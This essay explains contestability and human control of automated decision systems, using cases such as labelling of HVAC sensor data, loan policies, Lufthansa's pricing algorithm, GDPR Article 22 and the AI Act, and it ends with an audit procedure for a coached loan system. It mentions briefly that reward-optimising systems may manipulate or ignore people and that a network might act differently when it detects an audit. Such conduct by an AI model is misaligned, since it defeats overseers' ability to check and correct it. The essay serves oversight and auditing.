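Human reviewers usually end up rubber-stamping. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes this problem in companies that use AI agents to label data from heating and cooling equipment. If an agent labels a mixed-air temperature sensor as a discharge-air sensor, a monitoring program may report normal mixing as a failed heating coil, and a technician may be sent out unnecessarily. When a reviewer approves labels with one click, the record shows that a person approved each decision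 but not what they checked. Akhtar and Freeman propose storing every acceptance, rejection and edit as data, so that a manager could see, for instance, that a reviewer had approved 3,000 labels in a row without changing any.

### Contesting a decision

Contestability covers more people than coaching usually does. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) defines it as the ways people, including operators, those affected by a decision and third parties, can challenge what an algorithm decides. They may control the input data, request a revision or conduct an audit. Leofante and colleagues consider corrigibility narrower because it deals with systems that optimise a reward and may therefore have incentives to manipulate or ignore people. A loan program without such incentives can still be impossible to contest if the bank never responds to applicants' letters.

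People can contest a decision without knowing how the system reached it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Michael and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving each system a *compliance contract*, a formal list of the constraints that its decisions must satisfy. Lawyers and programmers identify the relevant laws and turn them into requirements that a program can check. Regulators and other interested parties review the result. When someone contests a decision, a program checks whether the decision met the contract.

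Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30 percent after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority cleared the airline of wrongdoing but said that the use of an algorithm had no bearing on its decision. Airlines sell similar seats in price tiers, so the researchers suggest two constraints. The airline must sell out the cheaper tiers before it offers more expensive ones, and a tier's price must stay within 30 percent of its average for that route and day over the previous five years. If the average was €200, any fare from €140 to €260 would meet the second constraint.

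To check an old fare, the airline needs a record of which seats were available at the time and the version of the algorithm that set the fare. A passenger can't learn from the contract whether 30 percent is a fair limit. Michael later added that such a check can show whether the machine acted appropriately in the contested case, but does little to build trust in decisions nobody contests.

A coached system can go further, because its rules show which policy it will apply next time. In his *ERCIM News* article, Michael claims that when someone contests a decision, the system can show that it complied with the coach's policy. That settles the matter for the phone's owner but not for a loan applicant, because the coach's policy may itself be unlawful. A bank could use both methods and check every new piece of advice against a compliance contract that its coaches can't edit.

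Michael's 2026 paper treats a system as contestable only if it registers an objection as a reason, compares it with what it already accepts, and revises its behaviour if the reason is good. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't meet this standard, because it only adds a data point for later training. Michael illustrates the standard with his 2024 workshop paper *Explanatory Compliance*, which specifies how a system incorporates, qualifies or rejects what people tell it. He concludes that explaining a decision and responding to a challenge both depend on these procedures. Since the system may reject an objection, the person who made it also needs to be told why and to have somebody to appeal to.

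According to Leofante and colleagues, contesting a system requires that it can explain its decisions and provide redress, that the challenger has grounds for the challenge, and that the two have a way to interact. Their example is a simple loan policy. Applicants with a job and no career breaks count as continuously employed. Continuously employed applicants get a loan, and everyone else is refused.

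A parent who took parental leave could challenge a bank's refusal, the reasoning behind it, or the policy as a whole. An explanation that only lists "career break" as the deciding factor gives her little basis for a challenge. She can see from the rules that the bank treats parental leave as a gap in employment, and she can object to that. If the bank agrees, it adds an exception, so other parents don't have to raise the same objection.

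Formal argumentation doesn't by itself guarantee that an objection prevails. Akhtar and Freeman's method gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 and then updates its strength repeatedly:

strength = σ(base score + 0.3 × supporters' strengths − 0.3 × attackers' strengths),

where σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A label's total is the strength of the arguments for it minus the strength of those against it. Suppose three agents each support the label "discharge air" with a base score of 0.8, which gives it a total of 2.34. A reviewer adds an objection, which enters with a base score of 0.85, and the total falls to 1.70. If no other label scores higher, the wrong label stays.

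Rejecting one of the agents' arguments would have lowered the total further, to 1.47, and the reviewer can keep rejecting arguments until another label wins. In Michael's protocol, one valid objection would have been enough. Scoring handles many weak reasons better, but the reviewer then has to check that the objection changed the result.

### What European law requires

European law already gives people some of these rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. If a company makes such a decision about someone under a contract or with their consent, they can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) notes that the right to contest is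 binding, whether or not a right to explanation is.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to explanation in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. A list of rules in plain words would be a good start toward such an explanation.

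Article 22 has two gaps that matter for coaching. It doesn't apply if a person makes the final decision after actually reviewing the case, rather than just signing off on the system's output. Michael's preferred arrangement, in which people approve each decision, can therefore remove the right to contest under that article. The right also concerns only the applicant's own case, so a bank can reverse its refusal of one parent and leave the rule unchanged.

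The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but do not yet apply as of December, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

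| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Let people contest solely automated decisions with significant effects (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (AI Act) | 2 August 2026 |
| Provide human oversight of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| Provide human oversight of high-risk systems in products such as medical devices (AI Act) | 2 August 2028 |

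Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems. It is less clear when this right takes effect. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right may be of little practical use before December 2027.

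According to Legal 500, systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is uncertain whether a few thousand coached rules would count as such a change. A related provision for systems that keep learning exempts changes that the provider planned and documented from the start, so the provider has good reason to document the coaching procedure before the first sale.

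### An audit of human control

An auditor can test most of the control argument directly. Suppose a bank uses a coached version of the loan policy and has kept 10,000 past applications. The auditor works on a copy of the system:

1. **Fix the version.** Save the policy, the priorities, any neural networks and the facts recorded for each application.
2. **Sample decisions.** Draw them at random, in the number needed for the objection rate the bank wants to rule out. Include decisions that nobody complained about.
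3. **Ask for reasons and test them.** Recompute each decision from the reported facts and rules. Then delete one of the reported rules. The argument should fail, and if the decision stands, the system should report a different argument for it.
4. **Predict the effect of some advice.** Before adding the advice, list the applications it should change.
5. **Add the advice and rerun everything.** Use the same interface as the bank's coaches, and compare reasons as well as decisions.
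6. **Undo it.** Withdraw the advice and rerun all the applications again. Every decision, reason and priority should match the saved version.
7. **Stop an action.** Start a task with many steps, interrupt it halfway, and record how many further steps the system takes.

For the fifth step, the auditor might add a rule that applicants with a job count as continuously employed if their only career break was parental leave. The results could look like this:

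| Applications | Number | Decisions changed | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new rule's conditions hold | 240 | 180 | The other 60 need a reason, such as excessive debts |
| The conditions are in dispute | 15 | 4 | The bank has to settle which rule should win |
| All others | 9,745 | 0 | Any change in a decision or a reason is a fault |

The last row is the most demanding. In a purely rule-based system, the auditor can insist on zero exceptions and investigate even one. If a neural network makes the decisions, the auditor has no explicit conditions for sorting the applications, and even a clean result covers only the cases tested. A network might also behave differently if it detected the audit, so the auditor should send some test cases through the bank's ordinary channels.

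These steps test the system, but the bank's staff need testing too. With the bank's permission, the auditor can plant 20 faulty decisions among those that the coaches review, some with the wrong outcome and some with the right outcome for a bad reason. If the coaches catch 19, they are paying attention. If they catch 8, the bank needs more reviewers or fewer automated decisions, even if the system did well.

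The auditor can also have a volunteer apply for a loan, be refused and object to the reason. The bank should be able to show who considered the objection, how long they took, what they answered and whether the policy changed. If the objection never reached anyone who could coach the system, the applicant had no control over the system, even if the bank did.
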